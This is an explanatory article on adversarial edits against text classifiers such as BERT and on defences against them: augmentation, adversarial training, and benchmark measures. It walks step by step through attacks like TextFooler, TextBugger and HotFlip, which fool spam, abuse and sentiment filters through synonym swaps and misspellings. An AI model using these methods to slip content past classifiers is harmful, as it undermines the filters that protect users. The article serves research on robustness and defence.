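# Defending text classifiers against adversarial edits: adversarial training, data augmentation and noise filtering

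## Adversarial edits and how a defence is scored

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. Email services use classifiers to filter spam, discussion sites use them to find abusive comments, and companies use them to sort customer reviews into positive and negative. Some people who write these texts want the classifier to get them wrong. Spammers, for example, have long misspelt words on purpose so that a message gets past the filter but the recipient can still read it (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019, *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*). Researchers have since written programs that search for such changes automatically, and other researchers have proposed ways for a classifier to withstand them.

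### From text to label

Most of this research uses sentiment classification, usually of film reviews. The classifier first splits a review into tokens, which may be whole words, single characters or pieces of words. BERT, a language model from 2018 that researchers often adapt into a classifier, uses word pieces: a common word is one token, and a rare word becomes several fragments. For each token the model holds an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. The layers of the network combine the embeddings into a representation of the whole text, and the last layer turns this into a score $z_k$ for each class $k$. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

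$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A review with a score of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" gets probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12, and the classifier labels it "positive". Many commercial services return these probabilities to the user along with the label, which is very useful to an attacker.

A classifier that works from a dictionary of whole words gives every string outside the dictionary the same "unknown" embedding, so one wrong letter in "terrible" can keep the model from using anything it learned about that word. The predicted class also changes as soon as another class scores higher, however small the margin. In a long review, the prediction may depend on a handful of words, and an attacker who finds them can leave the rest unchanged.

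### What counts as an adversarial edit

An adversarial edit is a change to a text, chosen to make a classifier err, that leaves the correct label unchanged for a human reader. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, write the condition for a classifier $F$, a text $X$ and an edited text $X_{adv}$ as

$$F(X_{adv}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{adv}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

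where Sim is a measure of similarity between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon$ is the lowest similarity allowed. All the edited versions of a text that the attacker may use make up its perturbation set.

The similarity condition is difficult to meet because any change to a sentence is visible, whereas an attacker can alter the pixels of an image too slightly for anyone to see. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, therefore set out four kinds of constraint: on meaning, on grammar, on the number of characters changed, and on whether a reader would suspect tampering. Which ones apply depends on the attacker's goal. For example, someone hiding plagiarism needs correct grammar, while someone distributing an illegal document may not care if readers notice the changes.

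Two outputs from one attack program show the difference between an adversarial edit and an edit that changes the meaning. Jin and colleagues attacked a classifier with the review "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Their program changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier reversed its answer. The review is just as unfavourable as before, so this is an adversarial edit. Run against BERT, the same program changed a review's praise of a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's answer changed from positive to negative, and a human reader's might well do the same. Morris and colleagues list this output as a violation of the constraint on meaning, and it would be odd to count BERT's new answer as a mistake.

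Whether an edit changes the label also depends on the task. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a sentence, but it changes the correct label if the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English.

Noise, meaning errors made without intent to fool the classifier, such as typos, can look exactly like an adversarial edit. "Beuatiful" for "beautiful" may be a typo or a change an attacker chose to fool the classifier. The effect on the classifier depends on which words are changed. In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) altered a random 10% of the words in film reviews and caused an error in 0.8% to 2.7% of cases, depending on the classifier and dataset. When they used the classifier to choose the words and the changes, they succeeded in 80.2% to 95.2% of cases and altered at most about 10% of the words. Good performance on noisy text is therefore weak evidence that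 a classifier can resist an attacker.

Edits that change the true label are a bigger problem for the published figures, because attack programs produce many of them. Jin and colleagues had two people label 100 film-review sentences with and without edits, and the labels agreed for 92%. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy ran a much larger test in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), with 378 participants and nine attack programs. Participants gave the expected label to 71.9% of the edited texts and 88.8% of the unedited ones, so the edits account for roughly 17 points of disagreement and the rest is ordinary confusion about what a review means. Results also varied widely between programs. Participants gave the expected label to 85.9% of the texts edited by TextFooler, the program by Jin and colleagues, which is not significantly below the rate for unedited texts. For two other programs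 the rate was 55.4%, close to chance.

An edit can preserve a text's label while changing its meaning. When Morris and colleagues asked judges whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, the average rating was 3.28 on a scale where 3 stands for "not sure" and 4 for "agree". They then raised the program's similarity thresholds until judges did agree, and added a grammar checker. Its success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on long film reviews and from 86.6% to 10.6% on single review sentences. Thresholds that strict presumably also reject some valid synonyms, so the true vulnerability probably lies between the original and reduced rates. Accuracy under attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which edits the attack was allowed to make.

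### A greedy attack, step by step

*TextAttack* (2020), which introduced a widely used software library, describes an attack as four parts: a goal, constraints, a way to generate changes and a search method. TextFooler is the standard example of an attack with a greedy search, which picks one word replacement at a time and does not revisit it. It needs only the classifier's probabilities.

The review and figures in this example are invented to show the procedure. For the review "A dull film with a clumsy plot", a classifier gives the label "negative" a probability of 0.97.

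1. **Rank the words.** The attacker deletes each word in turn and notes how far the probability of the correct class falls. Without "dull" it drops to 0.71, so "dull" has an importance of 0.26. "Clumsy" comes next with 0.17, and "film" has 0.01. If a deletion flips the answer by itself, TextFooler adds the gain of the newly winning class to the importance. It ignores function words such as "the", since replacing them would wreck the grammar.

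2. **List replacements for the top word.** The program takes up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in a set of word embeddings built to bring synonyms together, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The program discards words of a different part of speech, and any word that makes the whole sentence too dissimilar. Suppose that "boring", "tedious" and "flat" remain.

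3. **Try each one and keep the most damaging.** The three versions score 0.95, 0.93 and 0.78 for "negative". None of them flips the answer, so the attacker keeps "flat" and goes on to the next word.

4. **Repeat until the answer changes.** For "clumsy", the word "awkward" brings the probability down to 0.60 and "graceless" to 0.41. The classifier now answers "positive" and the attack stops. Had several words flipped the answer, TextFooler would have kept the one that left the sentence most similar to the original.

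The result, "A flat film with a graceless plot", is still a negative review. The attacker called the classifier 13 times: once for the original, seven times for the deletions and five times for the replacements.

An attack can't feasibly test every combination of replacements. With 50 possible replacements for each word, a 20-word sentence has about 10<sup>34</sup> versions. The greedy procedure tests at most 1,000 replacements, so it can miss a harmful combination, and a text it fails to break may still be vulnerable to a different search. Morris and colleagues compared it with a genetic algorithm under TextFooler's constraints. The genetic algorithm keeps a population of edited texts and recombines the best of them. Against BERT, it raised the success rate from 91.1% to 95.0%, but it needed about 3,226 queries per text, compared with 77 for the greedy search.

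Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking step, which selects the words to change. On single-sentence film reviews, Jin and colleagues cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about 17% of the words. When they picked the words at random and kept the rest of the procedure, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) follows the same outline but takes its replacement words from BERT. It ranks each word by masking it instead of deleting it. It then runs the sentence through an ordinary copy of BERT, which was originally trained to predict hidden words, and takes the most likely candidates at each position. The word to be replaced stays visible at this stage because, if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. When BERT splits a word into pieces, the program combines candidate pieces and keeps the combinations that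 BERT scores as most plausible. BERT's candidates include antonyms as readily as synonyms, so the program uses a dictionary to remove antonyms when the task is sentiment classification.

Replacements chosen this way suit their context, and the attack needs fewer queries. On long film reviews, it reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.4% with 454 queries per text, compared with 13.6% and 1,134 queries for TextFooler. But some of that advantage may come from edits that change a text's correct label. In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants gave the expected label to only 71.1% of BERT-Attack's outputs.

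### Misspellings and inserted text

An attacker can also change individual letters. TextBugger tries five changes to an important word. With "foolish", it can insert a space ("f oolish"), delete a letter ("folish"), swap two letters ("fooilsh"), substitute a lookalike or neighbouring character ("fo0lish") or use a near-synonym ("silly"). It applies the change that most lowers the probability of the correct class. For long texts, it saves queries by ranking the sentences first and then the words within them. Li and colleagues tested TextBugger on the commercial sentiment services of the time and reported a 100% success rate on film reviews against Amazon's and Microsoft's services.

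Pruthi and colleagues found that models that read characters or word pieces are more vulnerable to misspellings than whole-word models, even though most of a misspelt word is still there. A whole-word model treats nearly every misspelling as the same "unknown" word, while a word-piece model receives a different input for each one, which gives the attacker more to choose from. They allowed edits only between the first and last letters of words with four or more letters, because psycholinguistic studies suggest that people can still read such words. A single well-chosen edit per sentence reduced a BERT sentiment classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%.

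Other attacks add text. BAE, described in *Breaking BERT* (2025), uses a masked language model to insert new tokens as well as replace existing ones. In reading comprehension, where a program answers questions about a passage, researchers have caused wrong answers by appending a distracting sentence to the passage. Paraphrase attacks reword the whole sentence. Most published defences were designed for word substitution, and a defence against synonym swaps may not work against an attack that adds a stray space.

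### What the attacker knows

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each embedding affects the output. The attacker can then rank the words with very little computation. TextBugger has a version that works this way.

In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send texts and see the classifier's output. If the classifier returns probabilities, the attacker can run a score-based attack such as TextFooler, which uses changes in those probabilities to tell whether a replacement brings the search closer to success, even when the label stays the same. If the classifier returns only the label, the attacker lacks this guidance and needs a decision-based attack, which is considerably harder to carry out. An attacker may also know which defence is in place and design an adaptive attack against it.

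An attacker with no access to the target classifier can prepare edits on a substitute model and hope that they also fool the target. Jin and colleagues tested this with long, edited film reviews that had each fooled one classifier. Other classifiers still classified 74.9% to 90.2% of them correctly, so most of the edits exploited weaknesses specific to the original model.

### Four measures and one set of rules

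Papers on defences used to choose their own attack settings, which made their results impossible to compare. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested eleven defences, one of them their own, under common rules, and reported four measures:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unedited test texts that the classifier gets right.
- Accuracy under attack is the share of test texts that it still gets right after the attacker has searched for a harmful edit. A text that it got wrong from the start counts as wrong here too.
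- Attack success rate is the share of attacked texts on which the attacker causes an error. Normally the attacker tries only texts that the classifier first got right.
- Number of queries is how many times, on average, the attacker calls the classifier for each text. A higher number means a more expensive attack.

The benchmark uses two datasets. AG News holds short news items in four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology), and IMDB holds long film reviews, positive or negative. The attacks are TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, under these limits:

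| Rule | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a text | 44 words | 208 words |
| Lowest similarity to the original | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Replacements per word | 50 | 50 |
| Largest share of words changed | 30% (about 13 words) | 10% (about 21 words) |
| Query limit | 50 × length (about 2,200) | 50 × length (about 10,400) |

The similarity is the cosine between the embeddings of the two whole texts. Li and colleagues chose 50 replacements because longer lists hardly lowered accuracy further and included words that were not synonyms. They capped the share of changed words because some attack programs would otherwise rewrite every word. The query limit follows from the greedy search, which replaces each word at most once and has at most 50 candidates for it.

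They also set a rule for defenders, who may not see the attacker's synonym set (the list of replacements allowed for each word). Attackers and defenders build their lists from different embeddings, but for words that both lists cover, about 73% of the defender's synonyms are also on the attacker's list.

These rules are looser than those that satisfied the judges in Morris and colleagues' study, which required a sentence similarity of 0.98. Some of the edits counted against a classifier in this benchmark will therefore have changed the text's meaning. This matters less for ranking defences than for judging how fragile each one is, because all of them face the same rules.

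An undefended BERT classifier shows how the measures fit together. On AG News its clean accuracy is 94.5%, and its accuracy under TextFooler is 19.1%. The attack has cost it 75.4 points. The success rate leaves out texts that were wrong to begin with, so it divides this loss by the clean accuracy:

$$\frac{94.5 - 19.1}{94.5} \approx 79.8\%$$

Li and colleagues report 79.6%. The small gap arises because they measured clean accuracy on the whole test set and the other three quantities on 1,000 texts drawn at random from it. Their figures imply that the classifier got about 936 of those 1,000 right before the attack. TextFooler changed the classifier's answer on about 745 of these and failed on the other 191. It needed 317 queries per text on average, far below the limit, because it stops as soon as the answer changes.

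A sample of 1,000 also leaves a margin of error of about 2.4 points in either direction for a value near 19%, so a lead of one or two points between defences means little. For reasons like this, Wang and Lin (2025), whose later benchmark *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* covers six datasets, argue for attacking the whole test set. They keep the same four measures and still rely on TextFooler and TextBugger, partly because the standard software libraries include few attacks from after 2020.

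The success rate can mislead when read alone. If one classifier's accuracy falls from 60% to 45% under attack and another's falls from 95% to 60%, the attacker succeeds 25% of the time against the first and 37% against the second, yet the second gets more texts right both with and without the attack. Wang and Lin left generative language models out of their main comparison for this reason. The two they tried, with 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, did worse on unedited texts than much smaller classifiers, and a low success rate against them would have looked like robustness.

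Data augmentation defends a classifier by changing its training data, adversarial training by changing its training objective, and input filters by changing the text before classification. Defences with a provable guarantee act on the training objective or the input.

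## Data augmentation with edited copies

Data augmentation adds altered copies of training texts to the training data, usually with the label of the original. If the data contain "A dull film with a clumsy plot" as a negative review, a developer might add "A dlul film with a clumsy plot" and "A boring film with a clumsy plot", both labeled negative. Researchers use the term loosely, but data augmentation can be distinguished from adversarial training because its copies do not depend on the weights of the model being trained.

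A method counts as data augmentation here if it creates edited copies without using the classifier being trained. Swapping random letters qualifies because it uses no model. Attacking an earlier classifier and training a new one on the resulting edits also qualifies. If the program attacks the classifier during its training, the procedure is adversarial training. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) uses the name "data augmentation" for a method that does not qualify, because it chooses which words to replace using the current model's gradients.

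### Random edits

The simplest copies contain random typing errors. In *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues sorted the misspellings and disguises they found in Facebook posts and earlier papers into ten types. For the phrase "Please like and share", these include swapped letters ("Plaese"), neighbouring keys ("Plwase"), stray spaces ("Pl ease") and repeated or missing vowels ("Pls likee"). A program can produce any of these at random. A classifier trained on the copies learns to treat a misspelt word much like the correct one, at least when the misspelling resembles those in training. The method suits ordinary typos but has failed against misspellings that an attacker chooses.

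Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, edit whole words. Their method, short for "easy data augmentation", makes each copy with one of four operations picked at random:

- Synonym replacement swaps a few words for dictionary synonyms, so that a "sad" comedy becomes a "lamentable" one.
- Random insertion takes a synonym of some word in the sentence and puts it at a random position.
- Random swap exchanges the positions of two words.
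- Random deletion removes each word with a fixed probability.

The number of words changed is $n = \alpha l$, where $l$ is the length of the sentence and $\alpha$ is the share of words to change, which the developer sets. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the program changes two words in a 20-word sentence. To resist an attack like TextFooler, the classifier needs to learn that replacing a word with a synonym can leave the label unchanged, and synonym replacement teaches it this. Swaps and deletions discourage it from relying on word order or on any single word.

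Wei and Zou tested EDA on five tasks with two older types of neural network. With 500 training examples, EDA raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 79.9%. With the full training sets, the gain was smaller, from 87.8% to 88.6%. They expected little gain for models such as BERT, which are already trained on a large amount of text. They did not test the models against attacks, so these figures measure only accuracy on unaltered text.

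Random edits can also make a sentence's label wrong. One of EDA's examples deletes the word "comedy" from a sentence about a "human comedy", and deleting "not" would do more harm. To check for this, Wei and Zou fed edited sentences to a classifier trained without them and found that its internal vectors stayed close to those of the originals. This is weak evidence, since a classifier insensitive to "not" would give the same result. *AEDA* (Karimi, Rossi and Prati, 2021) deletes nothing and only inserts random punctuation marks, which gave higher accuracy than EDA on all five of the paper's datasets. Neither method is a safe default, and *Random Text Perturbations Work, but not Always* (2022), which tested EDA-style edits on Chinese and English sentence matching, found that their benefit depends on the task.

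### Attack outputs added once

A developer can also generate the edited copies with an attack program. The developer trains a classifier, runs the program against it on the training texts, keeps the edited texts that the classifier misclassified, and trains a new classifier on the originals and these edited texts. The new classifier is therefore trained on replacements known to have caused errors, with the correct labels as long as the edits preserved them.

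*BERT is Robust!* tests this procedure with TextFooler and BERT. On AG News, the attack produced 103,026 edited texts, and training on them cut TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 56.2%. On Yelp customer reviews, it produced 179,335, and training on them raised the success rate from 90.5% to 95.1%. Clean accuracy fell by less than a point on both datasets. The paper suggests that training didn't help on Yelp because the classifier was too easy to fool. A greedy attack stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes, so when the classifier is easy to fool, the edited copies barely differ from the originals. On Yelp, 26% of the copies differed by only one or two words, compared with 11% on AG News.

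In their benchmark of defences, Li and colleagues point out that data augmentation with edited copies requires the developer to know the attack program in advance. With that knowledge, augmentation roughly doubled BERT's accuracy under attack by TextFooler.

### Mixing pairs of examples

Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, argue that attack outputs are too few to represent everything an attacker might try. Their method, MixADA, creates further examples by blending pairs from the enlarged training set. It can blend two originals, two attack outputs, or one of each:

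$$\hat{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \hat{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors that represent the two texts at one of BERT's upper layers, since words themselves cannot be averaged. The labels $y_i$ and $y_j$ are vectors with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for the others. The program draws the proportion $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, from a beta distribution with a single parameter that controls whether even or lopsided blends are more common. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, a positive review blended with a negative one gets the label "70% positive, 30% negative".

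The training loss combines the usual penalty for errors on the real texts with a penalty that grows as the predicted probabilities move away from the blended labels. This teaches the classifier to change its answer gradually between examples, where it might otherwise switch abruptly after a small change. MixADA only just meets the definition of augmentation, because the vectors come from the model being trained. It qualifies because the program picks the pairs and proportions at random, without searching for the model's weaknesses.

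Si and colleagues attacked every trained model afresh. These are their accuracies under TextFooler on 488 IMDB reviews, for BERT and for RoBERTa, a model of similar design, when the program blends only the single vector that summarises each text:

| Training data | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 1.6% | 6.4% |
| Originals and attack outputs | 3.1% | 12.5% |
| Originals and blends of originals | 2.7% | 22.3% |
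| MixADA | 17.4% | 49.2% |

Clean accuracy fell by about one point at most. The gains are large but not consistent. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, MixADA did no better against TextFooler than augmentation with attack outputs alone. *Adapters Mixup* (2024) applies the idea to adapters, small trainable modules added to a pre-trained model, and blends them instead of the examples.

### Paraphrases by translation and language models

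Synonym swaps don't change sentence structure. To vary the structure too, a developer can translate a text into German and back, which is called back-translation, or have a language model paraphrase it. By training on these copies, the classifier learns that very different sentences can have the same label.

Free rewording also makes it easier to change the meaning. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), on detecting machine-written text, keeps a paraphrase only if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the original's is at least 0.85. Lower cut-offs let in paraphrases with changed meanings, and higher ones removed useful variety. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) controls variety through the prompt. For each malicious instruction hidden in a document, a language model writes three versions in each of seven styles and must preserve the instruction's goal.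 The versions are written once, before training, and every later model uses the same set.

Larger language models do not necessarily write better training data. *ToxiGAN* (2026) compares ways to augment data for toxicity classifiers and finds that several large models, including GPT-4o, did not consistently beat back-translation or paraphrases from the older model T5, possibly because safety training makes the large models less likely to write toxic text. The comparison measures performance without an attack, and there is little evidence on how classifiers trained on such paraphrases perform under a fresh attack.

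### Edits that change the label

Counterfactual augmentation also adds edited copies, but the edit changes the correct label. A developer might turn "A dull film with a clumsy plot" into "A gripping film with a clever plot" and label it positive. Unlike ordinary augmentation, which trains the classifier to ignore certain changes, this trains it to respond to the changes that matter. Developers hope that a classifier trained on such pairs will stop relying on words that just happen to accompany a label, such as "film" if most of the negative reviews contain it.

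In *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, Lin (2025) tested this with copies written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The task was natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Lin took 1,500 sentence pairs from SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, and had Gemini rewrite the second sentence of each pair twice, once for each of the other two labels. He checked a tenth of the results by hand. He added the 3,000 new pairs to about 550,000 original ones to train ELECTRA-small, a compact language model.

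Accuracy on the new pairs rose from 83.2% to 90.6%, but the classifier had trained on those pairs. On a second set of Gemini's edits, which the classifier had not seen, accuracy rose from 85.0% to 87.9%. The second result is the better measure of what the classifier learned, and it is a fair gain for adding about 0.5% to the training data. Accuracy on the ordinary test set barely changed, from 89.0% to 89.1%, but this is less reassuring because Lin drew the 1,500 source pairs from that test set, so some of its sentences were already in the training data.

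In other studies, the effect depended on the quality of the edits and on the task. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a classifier judges the opinion expressed about each aspect of a product or service, such as the food or the waiters. Its accuracy on counterfactual test pairs was 62.8% without augmentation, 68.7% with edits from a simple prompt and 74.6% with edits that had passed a validation step. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that counterfactual copies generally made topic classifiers more robust but made an English inference classifier less robust.

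All three studies measure robustness as accuracy on additional counterfactuals, and none of these figures comes from a search for edits that make the classifier fail. A classifier can learn that replacing "dull" with "gripping" reverses a film review's label and still misclassify the review when an attacker replaces "dull" with "flat".

### Do the copies cover what an attacker will find?

The argument for label-preserving augmentation as a defence has four premises. First, a classifier misclassifies edited texts because it was trained on few texts like them. Second, the edited copies supply such texts with correct labels. Third, the copies are representative of the edits an attacker will find. Fourth, a classifier that fits the copies will also classify similar edits correctly. The second premise sometimes fails because attack programs can change a text's true label, but a developer can filter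 the copies. It is harder to make the copies representative of an attacker's edits.

Consider an AG News item of average length, 44 words, under the benchmark's limits. If the attacker changes exactly 13 words, the most allowed, there are $\binom{44}{13}$ ways to choose the positions and 50 options at each:

$$\binom{44}{13} \times 50^{13} \approx (5.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.2 \times 10^{22}) \approx 6 \times 10^{32}$$

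Variants with fewer changed words add less than 1% to this total. The similarity rule excludes many variants, but even if it allowed only three replacements per word, about 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> would remain. Adding attack outputs once typically supplies at most one edited copy of each text, which is why Li and colleagues call the method extremely insufficient. MixADA was a response to the same problem.

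However, a classifier does not need to learn each combination of edits separately, just as it can classify new film reviews well after seeing only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. The same 44-word text has only 2,200 single replacements, and most of those words recur in thousands of other texts. If the classifier learns that "tedious" can replace "dull" anywhere, it may cope with combinations it has never seen.

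But learning from a sample works well on typical cases, and an attacker looks for exceptions. If a classifier errs on one in a million variants of the news item, a test on 1,000 random variants would almost certainly find no errors, although the classifier would get about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> variants wrong. The greedy search moves towards an error instead of sampling at random, and often reaches one within a few hundred queries.

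Some experiments suggest that training on edited copies also protects a classifier against attacks it was not trained on. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) compares ordinary training with two kinds of augmentation that involve no attack program: back-translation and SSMBA, which corrupts parts of a text and has a language model fill them in. The test used A2T, a word-substitution attack with strict similarity rules, on 1,000 texts from each dataset. On IMDB, A2T's success rate against BERT fell from 42.9% to 33.1% with back-translation and to 29.5% with SSMBA, with no loss of accuracy on unattacked texts. In *BERT is Robust!*, the AG News classifier trained on TextFooler's outputs also became somewhat harder to fool with two other attacks.

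The benefit is much less dependable on other data. Augmenting with SSMBA raised A2T's success rate against RoBERTa from 18.6% to 21.8% on about 8,500 film-review sentences, and on SNLI neither kind of copy made any real difference to RoBERTa. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, likewise found that augmentation was their strongest defence on machine-written toxic statements but not on human-written Wikipedia comments.

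Adding more edited copies does not necessarily make a classifier more robust. Si and colleagues found this when they varied the share of training texts that they attacked from 25% to 100% on single-sentence reviews. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026), a model trained partly on passages with an added distracting sentence did best when these made up 10% or 20% of the data. Its performance collapsed at 30% and above, apparently because it had learned the quirks of that one attack. The choice of copies may matter more than their number. In *Enhancing Effectiveness and Robustness in a Low-Resource Regime via Decision-Boundary-aware Data Augmentation* (2024), copies made to lie near the boundary between two classes protected a classifier better than EDA's random ones.

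Attack outputs also reflect the errors of a classifier that the developer is about to replace. Si and colleagues used TextFooler to attack a BERT classifier on single-sentence reviews, which reduced its accuracy to 5.7%. They then trained a second BERT on the same data and changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The second model classified 45.4% of the same edited texts correctly, but its accuracy was only 3.5% when TextFooler attacked it directly. Its weaknesses differed from those of the first model, and a fixed set of copies cannot reflect such changes. Fresh copies made during training could in principle, but when Si and colleagues renewed MixADA's attack outputs in every pass through the data, the classifier became less robust than with a single set.

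## Adversarial training on edited text

Adversarial training generates new edits as the model's weights change, so the edits can target the model's current weaknesses. The methods described here edit a text's characters or words, while others perturb its embeddings.

### The objective and its inner search

Ordinary training searches for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low on average. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is high when the model gives a low probability to the correct label $y$ of a text $x$. Adversarial training replaces each text with the worst version in its perturbation set $S(x)$:

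$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the training data. The inner maximisation is an attack that searches for the edited text on which the current model has the highest loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on that text.

The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the correct class. In the invented example from the greedy attack, the classifier called the review "A dull film with a clumsy plot" negative with a probability of 0.97, which is a loss of 0.03. For the attacker's version, "A flat film with a graceless plot", it gives the negative class a probability of only 0.41, which is a loss of 0.89. A training step on the edited review therefore changes the weights much more than a step on the original.

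For images, a developer can approximate the inner maximum with little computation, because pixel values are continuous and the gradient gives a direction in which to adjust all of them at once. For text, the developer has to choose among separate alternatives, since there is no word part of the way from "dull" to "flat", and there are far too many combinations to test them all.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) prove in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that finding the most damaging set of replacements is NP-hard, even for some mathematically simple (convex) classifiers. This means that no known method solves every case in manageable time as texts get longer.

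Attack programs therefore use an approximation, usually a greedy search. Lei and colleagues show that greedy search reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score if the attacker's score is submodular, meaning that a replacement never adds more to the score after other words have changed than it would have added before. The proof covers two simplified networks, a convolutional network without its softmax layer and a recurrent network whose internal state is a single number. It does not cover models like BERT, in which two replacements together may do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

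Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, illustrate how greedy search can fail. After one replacement, the most damaging version of a review gives the correct class a probability of 0.60, and the second most damaging gives it 0.65. Greedy search continues from the first version and fails to fool the classifier, although further edits to the second would have succeeded. Their search, BFF, keeps a ranked list of the versions it has tried and can return to an earlier one. To reduce calls to the model, it masks each word to choose a position, then tries replacements only there. For a 44-word news item with 50 replacements per word, one step takes about 94 calls instead of 2,200.

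An imperfect search also weakens the training. If $A(x)$ is the edited text that a search finds within the perturbation set, then

$$L(\theta, A(x), y) \;\leq\; \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)$$

Training on $A(x)$ reduces a loss that may be well below the true worst-case loss, so the training loss can fall almost to zero even when a better search would still find harmful edits.

### The training loop

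The procedure alternates between attacking and training:

1. Train the classifier on unedited texts until it does the task well.
2. Run an attack against the current model on a sample of the training texts.
3. Add the edited texts to a pool, each with the label of its original.
4. Continue training on a mixture of the pool and the unedited data.
5. Go back to step 2 with the updated model.

Keeping unedited texts in the mixture protects clean accuracy. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, which introduced the A2T attack, writes the resulting objective as

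$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha\, L(\theta, A(\theta, x, y), y)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the edited texts and equals 1 in the paper's experiments. The attack $A$ depends on $\theta$ because it targets the current model.

Developers choose how often to generate new edits. Ivgi and Berant attack the classifier at every training step, so half of each batch is newly edited text. A2T attacks it once before each pass through the data, because an attack program often contains a second neural network, which may not fit in a GPU's memory alongside the classifier. A2T also stops each attack once the number of edited texts reaches 20% of the training set. Raising that share to as much as 100% did not make the classifier more robust.

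Ivgi and Berant compared renewed edits with edits that an attack program made once, before training. Their three datasets were film reviews, single sentences from reviews, and yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. They also tightened the rules for synonyms, because TextFooler's rules allowed "unconvincing" to replace "compelling". To measure accuracy under attack, they ran both BFF and TextFooler on every test text and counted the classifier as correct only if both attacks failed. Renewing the edits gave clearly higher accuracy under attack on all three datasets.

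Adversarial edits made only once did surprisingly badly in the same experiments. Adding four to eight random synonym variants of each text, without consulting any model, worked as well or better and took about a tenth of the training time. These results suggest that a developer who uses an attack program should run it throughout training. Si and colleagues' contrary result for MixADA may not apply here, because MixADA also blends examples.

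### Cheaper searches with gradients

TextFooler calls the model many times for each text it edits. An attacker with one text can tolerate this, but it takes a lot of compute for a developer with 100,000 texts. Because the developer has the model's weights during training, they can instead use gradients to assess many possible edits at once.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use gradients to choose character changes. Their classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the slot for that character. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ at position $i$ moves the 1 from slot $a$ to slot $b$. The estimated change in the loss is the difference between two derivatives:

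$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

HotFlip computes all these derivatives with one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, then uses them to estimate the effect of every possible single-character change and picks the largest. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols has 13,800 such changes, and measuring each one exactly would take 13,800 forward passes. In one of the paper's examples, HotFlip changed "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto, and the classifier switched its label from world news to science and technology with 95% confidence.

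The formula assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two characters, which is only roughly true. For words, Lei and colleagues warn that the embeddings of synonyms may lie quite far apart, so a local estimate can be badly wrong. The estimate also becomes outdated once another character changes. When HotFlip attacks a trained classifier, it therefore uses a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising partly edited texts and recomputes the gradients after each change. To save time in training, Ebrahimi and colleagues instead computed the gradients once per text and changed 20% of the characters at once.

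The HotFlip paper tested adversarial training on AG News with a character-level classifier. Training on HotFlip's gradient-guided edits cut the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%, and errors on unedited texts fell slightly, from 8.3% to 7.7%. Training on character changes found by random trial was much less effective, leaving the success rate at 95.6%, and perturbing the character embeddings left it at 87.4%.

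The attack still succeeded on more than two texts in three. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the beam search used in the test, which is strictly stronger than the one-step search used in training. This illustrates the inequality above, since a classifier can learn to resist everything a weak search finds and still fail against a stronger one.

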